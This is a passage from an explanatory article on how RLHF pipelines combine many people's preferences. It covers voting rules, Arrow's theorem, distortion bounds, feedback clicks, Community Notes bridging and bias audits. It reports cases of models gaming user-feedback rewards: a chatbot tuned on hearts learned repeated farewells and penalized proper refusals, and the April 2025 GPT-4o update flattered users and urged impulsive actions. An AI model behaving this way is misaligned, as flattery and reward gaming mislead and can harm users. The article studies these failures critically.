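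Freedman tested the system on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, with juries of 30 simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The most frequent winner was the same under all four voting rules in 7 of 9 cases when all jurors came from one century, but in 1 of 3 when the jury included all three centuries. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually chose one answer under plurality and instant-runoff voting and another under Borda and Copeland.

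The results also depended on which jurors were drawn. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times. On marriage, the mixed jury's most common winner under instant-runoff voting won in only 41% of the draws. A developer who uses one jury of 30 on a divisive question is therefore partly relying on chance, much like one who trains on a single sortition panel.

No real people took part. Freedman set the typical moral weights for each century by hand, giving the 16th-century majority, for example, strong positive weights on authority and purity. Three questions are too few to show how often voting rules disagree in practice, but they suggest a useful check. A developer who has the jurors' rankings can apply all four rules with almost no effort and find the questions on which the choice of rule changes the result.

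A jury is also easier to update than an ordinary reward model. Earlier research that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. If the developer keeps jurors from the last five rounds of recruitment, their opinions are two rounds old on average. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round, this delay adds an error of at most $2\delta$. A larger jury reduces sampling error, but enlarging it by retaining past jurors also keeps older opinions for longer.

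### Choosing a lottery that no other lottery beats

A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability. For every pair of responses, the developer calculates a margin, the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A lottery $p$ is maximal if it at least ties with every other lottery $q$:

$$\sum_{a,b} p(a)\, M(a,b)\, q(b) \ge 0 \qquad \text{for every lottery } q$$

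Here $M(a,b)$ is the margin of $a$ over $b$. If one response beats all the others in head-to-head votes, it gets probability 1. In the example, A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.4, so the model always gives A.

The maximal lottery mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 30 percentage points, B beats C by 50, and C beats A by 20. The lottery gives A 50% of the time, B 20%, and C 30%. Changing the groups' weights changes these probabilities gradually, whereas with two camps it has no effect until the smaller camp passes 50%.

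Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that a training method called Nash learning from human feedback leads to this lottery. The method trains the policy against an opposing policy, which is itself trained to produce responses people would prefer, and it uses predicted win rates instead of a single score per response. In their simulated colour experiments, a method from this family chose the majority's favorite with probability close to 1, whereas ordinary RLHF had chosen another colour. When preferences formed a cycle, it chose each colour about a third of the time.

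Like instant-runoff voting, the method is resistant to near-copies of a response, but it benefits the majority most. With a secular share of 51%, the policy always gives A, and the other 49% get nothing, when B would have given them 6. Despite the word "lottery", the method doesn't guarantee each group's favorite a proportional share, which matters to a developer who wants the model to represent minorities.

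### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that a perfect way to combine rankings doesn't exist, for a particular meaning of "perfect". With at least three options, no method can turn people's rankings into one group ranking and meet all these conditions:

1. The method works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
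3. The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
4. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count violates the third condition, which is why green could determine whether red or blue won in the colour example. Adjusting rater weights can't remove the conflict, because a weighted vote is still a method of combining rankings. Any pipeline that reduces many people's rankings to one must violate at least one of the conditions.

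Fair aggregation can still be possible under the theorem, and some rules can be better than others. The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two responses, because a majority vote then meets all the conditions. It also assumes that people could hold any ranking at all. On assisted dying, opinions may line up along a scale from permission to prohibition, with everyone preferring responses closer to their own position. In that case, an old result in voting theory shows that majority preferences can't run in a circle.

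The weighted average and MaxMin avoid the theorem by using the size of people's rewards as well as their rankings. They can meet similar conditions if one group's scores are comparable with another's. Maximal lotteries avoid the theorem by producing probabilities instead of a ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this type to satisfy suitably adapted versions of Arrow's conditions. This is a strong mathematical argument for using them, but the conditions don't require the rule to give a minority of 49% anything.

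### How much reward comparisons can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a rule for combining preferences can do, which Arrow's theorem does not. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward the trained policy delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users get on average half the reward they could have had.

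The result depends on how consistently people choose what they value more. Put rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and suppose a person prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_a - u_b))$, where $u$ is their reward. The number $\kappa$ measures how sharply choices follow rewards. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

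$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

Maximal lotteries achieve this limit, and the proof is short. Let $u$ be someone's reward from the lottery's response and $v$ their reward from the best policy's response. The lottery's expected margin with this person, its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, is $2\sigma(\kappa(u-v))-1$. This is never more than $\frac{\kappa}{2}u - tv$, where $t = (1-e^{-\kappa})/(1+e^{-\kappa})$. The first slope is the steepness of the curve at zero, and $t$ is its height at a reward difference of 1. A maximal lottery never loses on average, so if $W$ is its average reward and $W^*$ is the best policy's,

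$$0 \le \frac{\kappa}{2}W - tW^* \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{W^*}{W} \le \frac{\kappa}{2t}$$

The running example shows why sharper choices do more damage. With the rewards divided by 10, B has the highest average reward until the secular share reaches 60%. The table gives the share at which an ordinary reward model switches from B to A.

| Sharpness κ | Secular rater chooses A over B | Reward model puts A first above | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
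|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% of the time | 60.0% secular | 1.08 |
| 5 | 88% | 55.9% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 98% | 51.2% | 5.00 |

When raters choose inconsistently, their votes are more mixed on close calls than on clear ones, so the votes indicate how strongly they prefer one response. A rater who always chooses the better response votes the same way whether it is better by 1 point or 10. Screening raters for consistency can therefore make each vote more reliable while removing information about how much raters care.

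Ordinary RLHF and DPO do worse in theory than maximal lotteries. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting model, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $\kappa$, roughly twice the minimum when $\kappa$ is large. With the limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, and for some ways of choosing which responses to compare, it has no bound that depends on $\kappa$ alone. Maximal lotteries have the same guarantee with or without the limit.

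These are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't predict the loss in a real one. In the example with a 55% secular share, if raters always choose what they prefer, a maximal lottery selects A. The average reward is then 5.5, compared with 6 for B, which is a distortion of only 1.09. MaxMin would select B here, but it has no general advantage on this measure because it isn't designed to maximize average reward.

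### Asking people how much they care

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that rankings can hide strength of preference even when raters never disagree. The "voters" in their proof are questions put to the model, and the "candidates" are its strategies for answering. A cautious strategy, such as going back to check earlier steps, may do fairly well on every question but rarely be the best on any of them. Like response B, it loses comparisons despite a high average.

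They prove that training on comparisons alone can fall short of the best possible result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited data and no mistakes. In a small test on reasoning questions, they paired correct answers that included backtracking with correct answers that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases.

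Zhao and colleagues point to earlier work showing that adding a few numerical judgments to the rankings can keep the loss below a fixed factor. This remedy is relevant here even though the theorem isn't about social groups and a simulated rater can't establish what people prefer. A developer could ask some raters to score all three responses about assisted dying or to flag any they consider seriously harmful. The developer could then distinguish a population that values B at 6 from one that values it at 1.

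The developer still has to decide whether a 10 from one person equals a 10 from another, and the personal scoring habits described earlier make that uncertain. The developer could also collect many comparisons from each person and keep the rater identifiers. Gölz and colleagues note that one person's repeated noisy choices would reveal how much more that person values one response than another. Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this, because nobody has verified that real raters' noise follows the assumed formula.

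### Giving different groups different answers

A natural reply is that one policy doesn't have to serve everyone. If the model gives A to secular users and C to religious ones, everyone in the example gets 10, which no single response can achieve. Chatbots already have custom instructions and memory that could help them do this. A company could also offer several models and let people choose.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method for training one policy that adapts to the user's groups. People belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. The method combines what it has learned about each of a user's groups, and it extends the guarantee for maximal lotteries to every group on the developer's list.

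They tested it on real people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone. However, differences in taste over coffee are easier to accommodate than differences over assisted dying. A second experiment used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question.

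Even with personalization, the developer still has to choose the list of groups and a rule for aggregating preferences when people within a group disagree. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when group membership gives no information about preferences, personalization can't improve the worst-case guarantee. Personalizing for small groups also requires a large dataset, because a group that makes up 1% of users supplies only about 1% of the comparisons.

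All the groups share a starting model and a limit on how far the policy may move from it. Suppose the starting model gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each, and the limit is a KL divergence of 2. Secular users can then get A every time, but religious users can get C at most 58% of the time. The distortion as defined could still be 1 for the religious group, because it compares the policy only with the best policy the limit allows. An auditor should therefore also report the reward each group could get without the limit.

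Matching answers to groups can also mean telling people mainly what they already believe, which is close to the sycophancy developers try to remove. When they ask for help with a decision, some users may prefer a balanced response even if their group usually prefers a one-sided argument. Letting individuals choose, and showing them what they have chosen, avoids guessing their views from their religion.

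For some decisions, an AI system can't give each group a separate answer. Freedman lists systems that moderate online communities and systems that help allocate donated organs. A forum has to either remove a post or leave it up, and a donated kidney can go to only one patient. The people affected may want opposite outcomes, so the developer still has to choose a rule for combining their preferences.

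## Feedback that users volunteer

With a thumbs-up button, users decide whether to give feedback, how often, and on which answers. Their effective shares can therefore be very unequal even if the developer hasn't screened or weighted anyone.

### Who clicks, and how often

Suppose a chatbot has two equally large groups of users, and 2% of the first group ever click a feedback button, compared with 6% of the second. Through this self-selection, the second group supplies 75% of the people whose feedback reaches training. Heavy use is a separate effect, which depends on how many times each person clicks. The table assumes 10,000 users per group, with those who click averaging 5 clicks each in the first group and 10 in the second.

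| | First group | Second group | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Users who click | 200 | 600 | 75% |
| Clicks | 1,000 | 6,000 | 86% |
| Total weight after dividing by each user's clicks | 200 | 600 | 75% |
| Total weight after also matching the user base | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Dividing the weight of each rating by the number of ratings that person gave corrects for heavy use, but not for self-selection in who gives feedback. Developers can correct for self-selection by weighting groups to match their shares of the user base, but only if they know which group each user belongs to and if, within each group, the people who give feedback resemble those who don't.

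Volunteered ratings may not represent the opinions of all users, because an opinion can itself be the reason someone clicks a rating button. Suppose half of all users like an answer and half dislike it, but 2% of those who like it click and 6% of those who dislike it do. Three quarters of the clicks are then negative. If likes and dislikes are equally common in every demographic group, demographic weights can't correct this. A developer can estimate the bias by asking a random sample of users to rate answers and comparing their ratings with the volunteered ones.

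Organized groups can also try to shift a model by voting together. Dividing by count doesn't stop them, because it treats every account as a separate person.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emojis that users can attach to its replies. A heart concerns one reply, so there is no pair to compare. Their reward model instead learns a score $u$ for each reply from the loss

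$$\ell = -s\log\sigma(u) - (1-s)\log\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. The zeros include people who disliked the reply and people who liked it but never click. The model therefore learns a mixture of approval and clicking habits. If the two groups above each love a different style of answer, one style gets hearts from 1% of all users and the other from 3%, even though the two groups feel equally strongly.

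Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. Han and colleagues raised that share to 10% in their million training examples, so each hearted message counts about 111 times as much relative to an unmarked one as it would at the natural rate. This strengthens the signal, but it still comes from the same users.

They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both trained on annotators' judgments.

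| Weight on hearts | Hearts received in live tests | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the model learned to say goodbye. Both versions tuned on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the version with the higher weight sometimes repeated its farewells when the user had typed gibberish. Because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing, the reward model also penalized some appropriate refusals.

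Hearts were most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. People who use the chatbot for company may therefore have influenced how it talks to everyone else, though Han and colleagues didn't break the results down by users' backgrounds or opinions.

The gain from the smaller weight is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The calculation treats each prompt as independent, so the interval is too narrow if some users sent many of the prompts.

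### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

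OpenAI didn't publish the weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the feedback signal. The primary signal has a weight of 1, and the starting model gives both answers equally often.

| Weight on user feedback | Flattering answer's combined lead | Policy gives the flattering answer, β = 0.1 |
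|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | 5% |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 38% |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | 62% |

The primary signal penalizes flattery equally in every row, but it loses influence as the other signal's weight grows. An auditor therefore needs to know the weight of each reward signal as well as the weights of the people whose feedback produced it.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in live trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. None of the evaluations required before launch tracked sycophancy. The live trials also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they probably shared a bias with the training signal.

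The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then committed to blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had already said in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was revising how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

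The episode is good evidence that changing the mix of reward signals can change a model's behavior, although OpenAI changed several things at once and couldn't isolate the effect of the clicks. It isn't evidence of a political shift, because OpenAI didn't discuss political views in its account, and a model that agrees with whoever is talking would agree with conservatives and liberals alike. To show that volunteered feedback moved a model toward one political side, researchers would need to know who clicked and how the model's answers to neutrally worded questions changed.

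### A developer's account from 2026

Researchers at Meta later used clicks more cautiously. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on models for the AI characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering.

The researchers tried to predict five signals, including heart reactions and written complaints, but ended up relying on only two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these predictions to select responses for the model to imitate. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

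Selecting examples still gives influence to the people who click, because the model imitates responses that they are likely to favor. Among the main limits on their data, Nie and colleagues list a cap of 3% of conversations for any one character, but no cap for any one user. Their goal was engagement, so they were cautious because of noise rather than unequal representation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the account may not match what Meta does now.

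### Why exaggeration can pay

As the colour example showed, contributors can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two raters and two responses. To make the paper's example concrete, suppose the first rater values only clarity and the second values only humour. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on humour.

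| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| First rater's reward after pretending to dislike humor | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, a developer who adds up the reported rewards selects A. The first rater doesn't mind humor but can gain 0.25 by pretending to dislike it, which leads the developer to select B. The second rater then loses everything. A similar false report can also manipulate the rule that protects the worst-off group, because it makes the first rater look badly served. In the worst case, one dishonest rater can remove almost all the benefit that everyone else would have received.

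A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any such method can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, where $k$ is the number of raters. The proof relies on a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite. With three or more options, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. A rule that follows one person out of 100 can choose an option that the other 99 don't want.

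### What the median prevents and what it costs

The researchers avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of a response independently, for example by making it funnier without making it less clear. Their method estimates how much each rater values each quality, takes the median across raters, and tunes the policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates.

Suppose five raters value humor at −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. The mean is −0.2 and the median is −1, so both rules reduce humor. If the last rater claims a value of 10, the mean rises to 1.4 and the model becomes funnier, but the median stays at −1, so under the median rule the rater gains nothing by exaggerating. Raters still have some incentive to misreport because the developer has to estimate these values from a limited number of comparisons, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

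The median also ignores honest differences in how much people care, so the method in effect takes a majority vote on each quality. If three raters value humor at −1 and two truly value it at 10, the mean is 3.4, and more humor would raise the average reward. But the median is −1, so the model removes humor.

Ignoring constants, and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible responses, the researchers' limit on the loss of average reward has the form

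$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of qualities and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. The first term shrinks as more raters join, because the proof assumes that the median then approaches the mean. That is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average, but it fails for lopsided opinions. With 60% of raters at −1 and 40% at 10, the gap stays at 4.4 however many raters there are.

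The second term makes the method poorly suited to volunteered feedback. If the number of raters doubles, each one must supply four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, but most people who give feedback do so rarely. The theory also assumes that the developer assigns the comparisons and that the raters represent the population, so it doesn't address self-selection. The method's guarantee covers one person misreporting alone, not a group acting together, and the paper contains no experiments.

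### How bridging works

*Bridging* gives credit to an item when people who usually disagree both approve of it. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter and used the system's original name, predict user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

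$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a general mean, and $i_u$ reflects how generously this user rates. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on the same scale of viewpoints, and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after the model has accounted for viewpoints. Users don't have to state their politics, because the software estimates every term from the ratings.

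If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the product $f_u f_n$ accounts for the split. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the note then gets a large viewpoint factor and a small helpfulness term, $i_n$. If both sides like it, only a high $i_n$ can account for the ratings. Wojcik and colleagues also penalize large values of $\mu$, $i_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so the model attributes as much as it can to viewpoint before using the other terms. In their version, the system showed a note to the public if $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

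Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have a viewpoint of −1. Set $\mu$ to 0.3 and every $i_u$ to 0, and ignore the penalties.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among the 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Approval among the 20% | 10% | 75% |
| Overall approval | 82% | 75% |
| Viewpoint factor $f_n$ | 0.45 | 0 |
| Helpfulness $i_n$ | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Shown | No | Yes |

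The partisan note scores higher on overall approval but lower on helpfulness. The second calculation gives the two viewpoints equal influence, although one has four times as many raters. Bridging can therefore correct for some self-selection by viewpoint without population figures. The correction is imperfect in practice because the software has to find the midpoint between the viewpoints from the same unbalanced ratings.

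Volunteering still affects the ratings in other ways. Raters in the early data made 21 ratings on average, but the median was 8, so frequent raters count for more. People mostly rated notes they came across while using Twitter, so the post author's followers are overrepresented.

The system also excluded most raters from its final scores. Of 7,544 raters, 3,261 met the minimum activity requirements, and quality filters then removed about half of those. One filter required at least 66% of a rater's eligible ratings to match the system's provisional verdicts. Like the agreement scores discussed earlier, this filter can remove careful raters with unusual views, although the verdicts are based on agreement across viewpoints.

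X has since changed the system. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) lists additional models for topics and groups, as well as a requirement that a note's viewpoint factor be between −0.5 and 0.5.

### Evidence from Community Notes

Wojcik and colleagues tested the notes by surveying Twitter users who were randomly shown a misleading post with or without its note. In December 2021, notes that the bridging model selected made people 41% less likely to agree with the post. Notes selected by a simpler rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favorable, reduced agreement by 22%. Compared with the baseline rules, bridging also raised the notes' perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

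In April 2022, a second survey with a different set of 46 notes found a reduction of 26%. The researchers had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result in that survey may have been partly luck. The second survey also included some notes that scored below the threshold for public display, which could have made the measured reduction smaller.

Even with bridging, a political gap remained. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In a separate live experiment, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. That experiment compared notes with no notes, so it can't show that bridging was better than another way of choosing notes. Twitter's own staff did all this research, and it covers only the early US version of the program.

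### Whether bridging favors uncontroversial answers

The main objection is that people on both sides may approve of a note because it is bland, and reject an accurate one because it is unwelcome. Suppose an accurate note gets 100% approval from one side and 30% from the other. With the same mean as before, its helpfulness term is 0.35, so the system doesn't show it. Wojcik and colleagues accepted such omissions because they considered showing a poor note worse than missing a good one. Their surveys can't measure how many accurate notes the algorithm left out, because they tested notes it had scored highly.

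The objection is more serious for a chatbot because it usually has to answer, whereas Community Notes can leave a post without a note. On assisted dying, a bridging score would probably favor a response that sets out both sides, and many users would accept that. On vaccine safety, it could reject a correct answer, as could the cautious rule described earlier. A developer could reduce this risk by checking facts first and using bridging only to choose among accurate answers.

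None of these studies used a bridging score to train a language model, so its effect on a chatbot's viewpoint is still an open question. Ordinary clicks would also be hard to use, because the Community Notes model needed at least five ratings per note from people who had also rated other notes, and a chatbot's reply usually has one reader. To test bridging, a developer would again have to recruit raters, and show the same responses to many people with different views.

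## Testing for skew in the data, the reward model and the finished model

An audit for viewpoint skew also starts by showing the same responses to people with different views. It then checks the ratings, the reward model and the finished model, in that order. Each result may seem to show more than the test measures.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Shared items that every group rates | Whether groups judge the same answers differently | Whether the difference reaches the model |
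| Influence functions | Which judgments pull the reward model away from a chosen standard | Whether the standard is a fair one |
| Retraining with a group removed or reweighted | How much that group, or its weight, changes the model | What people rejected at screening would have added |
| Reward scores compared with each group's choices or survey answers | Whose choices the reward model matches best | Why it matches them |
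| Approval of finished answers, by group | Which groups the model serves better | Which stage of training caused the gap |
| Versions of the model trained with different weights | How much of the gap comes from the weights | Whether other raters would have produced the same gap |

### Comparing groups on the same items

To compare groups on the same topics, a developer can mix a few hundred shared pairs into everyone's ordinary work, in random order.

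The simplest test on these pairs compares agreement within groups with agreement between them. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the fractions of two groups that prefer answer A. Two random members of the first group agree with probability $p_1^2 + (1-p_1)^2$, and one member of each group agree with probability $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Averaging the two within-group rates and subtracting the between-group rate leaves

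$$\text{within} - \text{between} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

In the assisted dying example, 80% of secular raters and 30% of religious raters prefer the permissive answer. Two randomly chosen raters agree 68% of the time if both are secular, 58% if both are religious and 38% if they come from different groups. The average of the two within-group rates is 63%, which is 25 points higher than the rate between groups. This difference equals the square of the 50-point gap between the groups' preferences (0.5² = 0.25).

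Because the formula squares the gap, differences in opposite directions can't cancel. It will detect the disagreement between two groups that disagree on every item, even if each prefers A half the time overall. But squaring also hides small gaps. A 10-point difference in preference changes agreement by only 1 point, yet tuning can turn that 10-point difference into a very different policy, so the auditor should also compare the groups' preferences directly, topic by topic.

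Groups overlap, so a difference between religious and secular raters may really be a difference between old and young. A regression can estimate each trait's association with the ratings while holding the others fixed. For pairs in which one answer leans toward permission, the chance $P_{ij}$ that rater $i$ picks that answer on item $j$ might follow

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = a_j + b_1\,\text{religious}_i + b_2\,\text{age}_i + u_i$$

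where $a_j$ allows for differences between items and $u_i$ allows for one person's judgments resembling each other. Without $u_i$, the analysis would treat a hundred clicks from one person as a hundred people.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine traits of PRISM's participants one at a time, comparing how much each group said it valued qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety. Religion, location and ethnicity had the clearest associations with these scores, and groups differed most on values, creativity, safety and diversity. Black participants, for example, tended to give higher scores to creativity, diversity and personalization. The researchers suggest a cultural explanation, but participants scored each quality from 0 to 100, so a habit of giving high numbers could have contributed. The researchers also found differences in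 participants' choices between responses, which a scoring habit can't explain as easily. Because religion and location are closely related, testing the traits separately can't show which of the two accounts for a difference.

### Whether groups mean the same thing by "helpful"

Two groups can share an opinion and still rate the same response differently because they interpret the instructions differently. To check for this, a developer can have raters score the parts of a response as well as the whole, then estimate how much each part affects each group's overall score.

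Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, describe a simulated expert rater whose overall score is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. A hypothetical second group might differ only in liking long answers, with a weight of +0.33 for verbosity. If one answer is half a point less correct than another but two points more verbose, the expert scores it 1.18 lower and the second group scores it 0.14 higher. If the longer answer also argues for permission, the second group will look more permissive than it is. Comparing pairs of answers of similar length would expose the mistake.

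Guidelines also leave raters some discretion, especially when two criteria conflict. A developer can measure how groups use it by collecting pairs in which one response is more helpful and the other is safer, and recording how often each group picks the safer one. If one group does so 70% of the time and another 45%, changing the groups' weights will change how much safety counts relative to helpfulness, even if the guidelines stay the same. The developer can also measure how often each group rejects a response that every written criterion favors. A high rate in one group may mean that its members are careless, or that they care about something the criteria leave out. Their written reasons can help distinguish the two.

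### Changes within a rating session

The same person may also judge differently at the end of a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for one possible cause, the strain of working for long periods with distressing material. They predict that strained raters increasingly favor responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper contains a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no empirical results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and little from preference ranking.

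The idea is worth testing because a small shift in raters' judgments could become a much larger one in the model. If strain affects 20% of judgments and makes raters 15 points more likely to choose the validating answer, the pool's preference for it rises by 3 points. Starting from an even split, that creates a score gap of 0.12, and a policy with β = 0.1 would give the validating answer 77% of the time. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make it harder to measure, because raters' judgments would no longer be independent. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide as much information as 48 independent raters.

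A developer with timestamps and rater identifiers can test whether raters' choices drift during a session by placing the same pairs of responses at random points in different people's sessions. If choices on these pairs change with time on task, the topic can't be the reason, but the developer still has to rule out changes in the guidelines. Without random placement, a group that works longer shifts or gets more distressing prompts could appear to have different values when it is only more tired.

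### Tracing a result to individual judgments

A difference between groups in the data may have little effect on the reward model. *Influence functions* estimate how a validation result would change if training counted one judgment slightly more. For judgment $i$, the formula is

$$\text{influence}_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The last term, $\nabla \ell_i$, is the slope of the judgment's loss, which determines the direction in which training on that judgment moves the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move. The first term converts the resulting movement into a change in $L_{\text{val}}$, the loss on a separate validation set. A positive influence means extra weight on this judgment would raise the validation loss.

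With two answers and a single score gap, one can work this out by hand. Let $q$ be the fraction of the training pool that prefers the permissive answer and $v$ the fraction of the validation set that does. The formula then gives

$$\text{judgment for permission: } \frac{q-v}{q} \qquad\qquad \text{judgment for prohibition: } -\frac{q-v}{1-q}$$

The earlier pool of 800 secular and 200 religious raters preferred the permissive answer 70% of the time, compared with 55% in the target population. If the validation set matches the population, each judgment for permission has an influence of +0.21 and each judgment for prohibition −0.50. The signs show that the pool already has too many judgments for permission, not that the people who made them were mistaken.

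Real reward models have too many parameters to calculate $H^{-1}$ directly. Min and colleagues approximate it from the slopes of individual judgments, after compressing each slope from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 judgments, the compression took 11.1 hours on their hardware, and the influence calculation took about a minute and a half.

They tested whether the scores could find biased labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They started with 15,000 comparisons about helpfulness and reversed some of the choices so that the longer response won in one dataset and the more flattering response won in another. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset. The validation sets contained pairs in which the better answer was concise or free of flattery.

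| | Length bias | Flattery bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choices reversed | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Validation pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| Detection score (AUC) | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| Other scoring methods | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed judgment gets a higher influence than a randomly chosen intact one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method worked better for length, which is easy to recognize, than for flattery, which depends on context.

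The researchers then applied the length test to the original labels. Among the 100 judgments with the most harmful influence, human checkers considered 47 mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they considered 13 mislabeled. The method found errors at more than three times the base rate, but a developer who deleted everything it flagged would have removed more acceptable judgments than bad ones. The scores are better suited to deciding which judgments a person should read first.

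Whoever chooses the validation set decides what counts as bias, as with the target set for learned weights. When Min and colleagues took validation pairs from a different dataset, the score for detecting length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.620. On contested questions, a validation set of religious raters' choices would make many secular raters' judgments look harmful, and a secular set would do the reverse. An auditor should build one validation set for each group and report how each group's training judgments affect every set. The study found that 50 validation pairs could be enough, so each set could be small, although the biases it tested were simpler than a difference in moral outlook.

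### Removing a group or changing its weight

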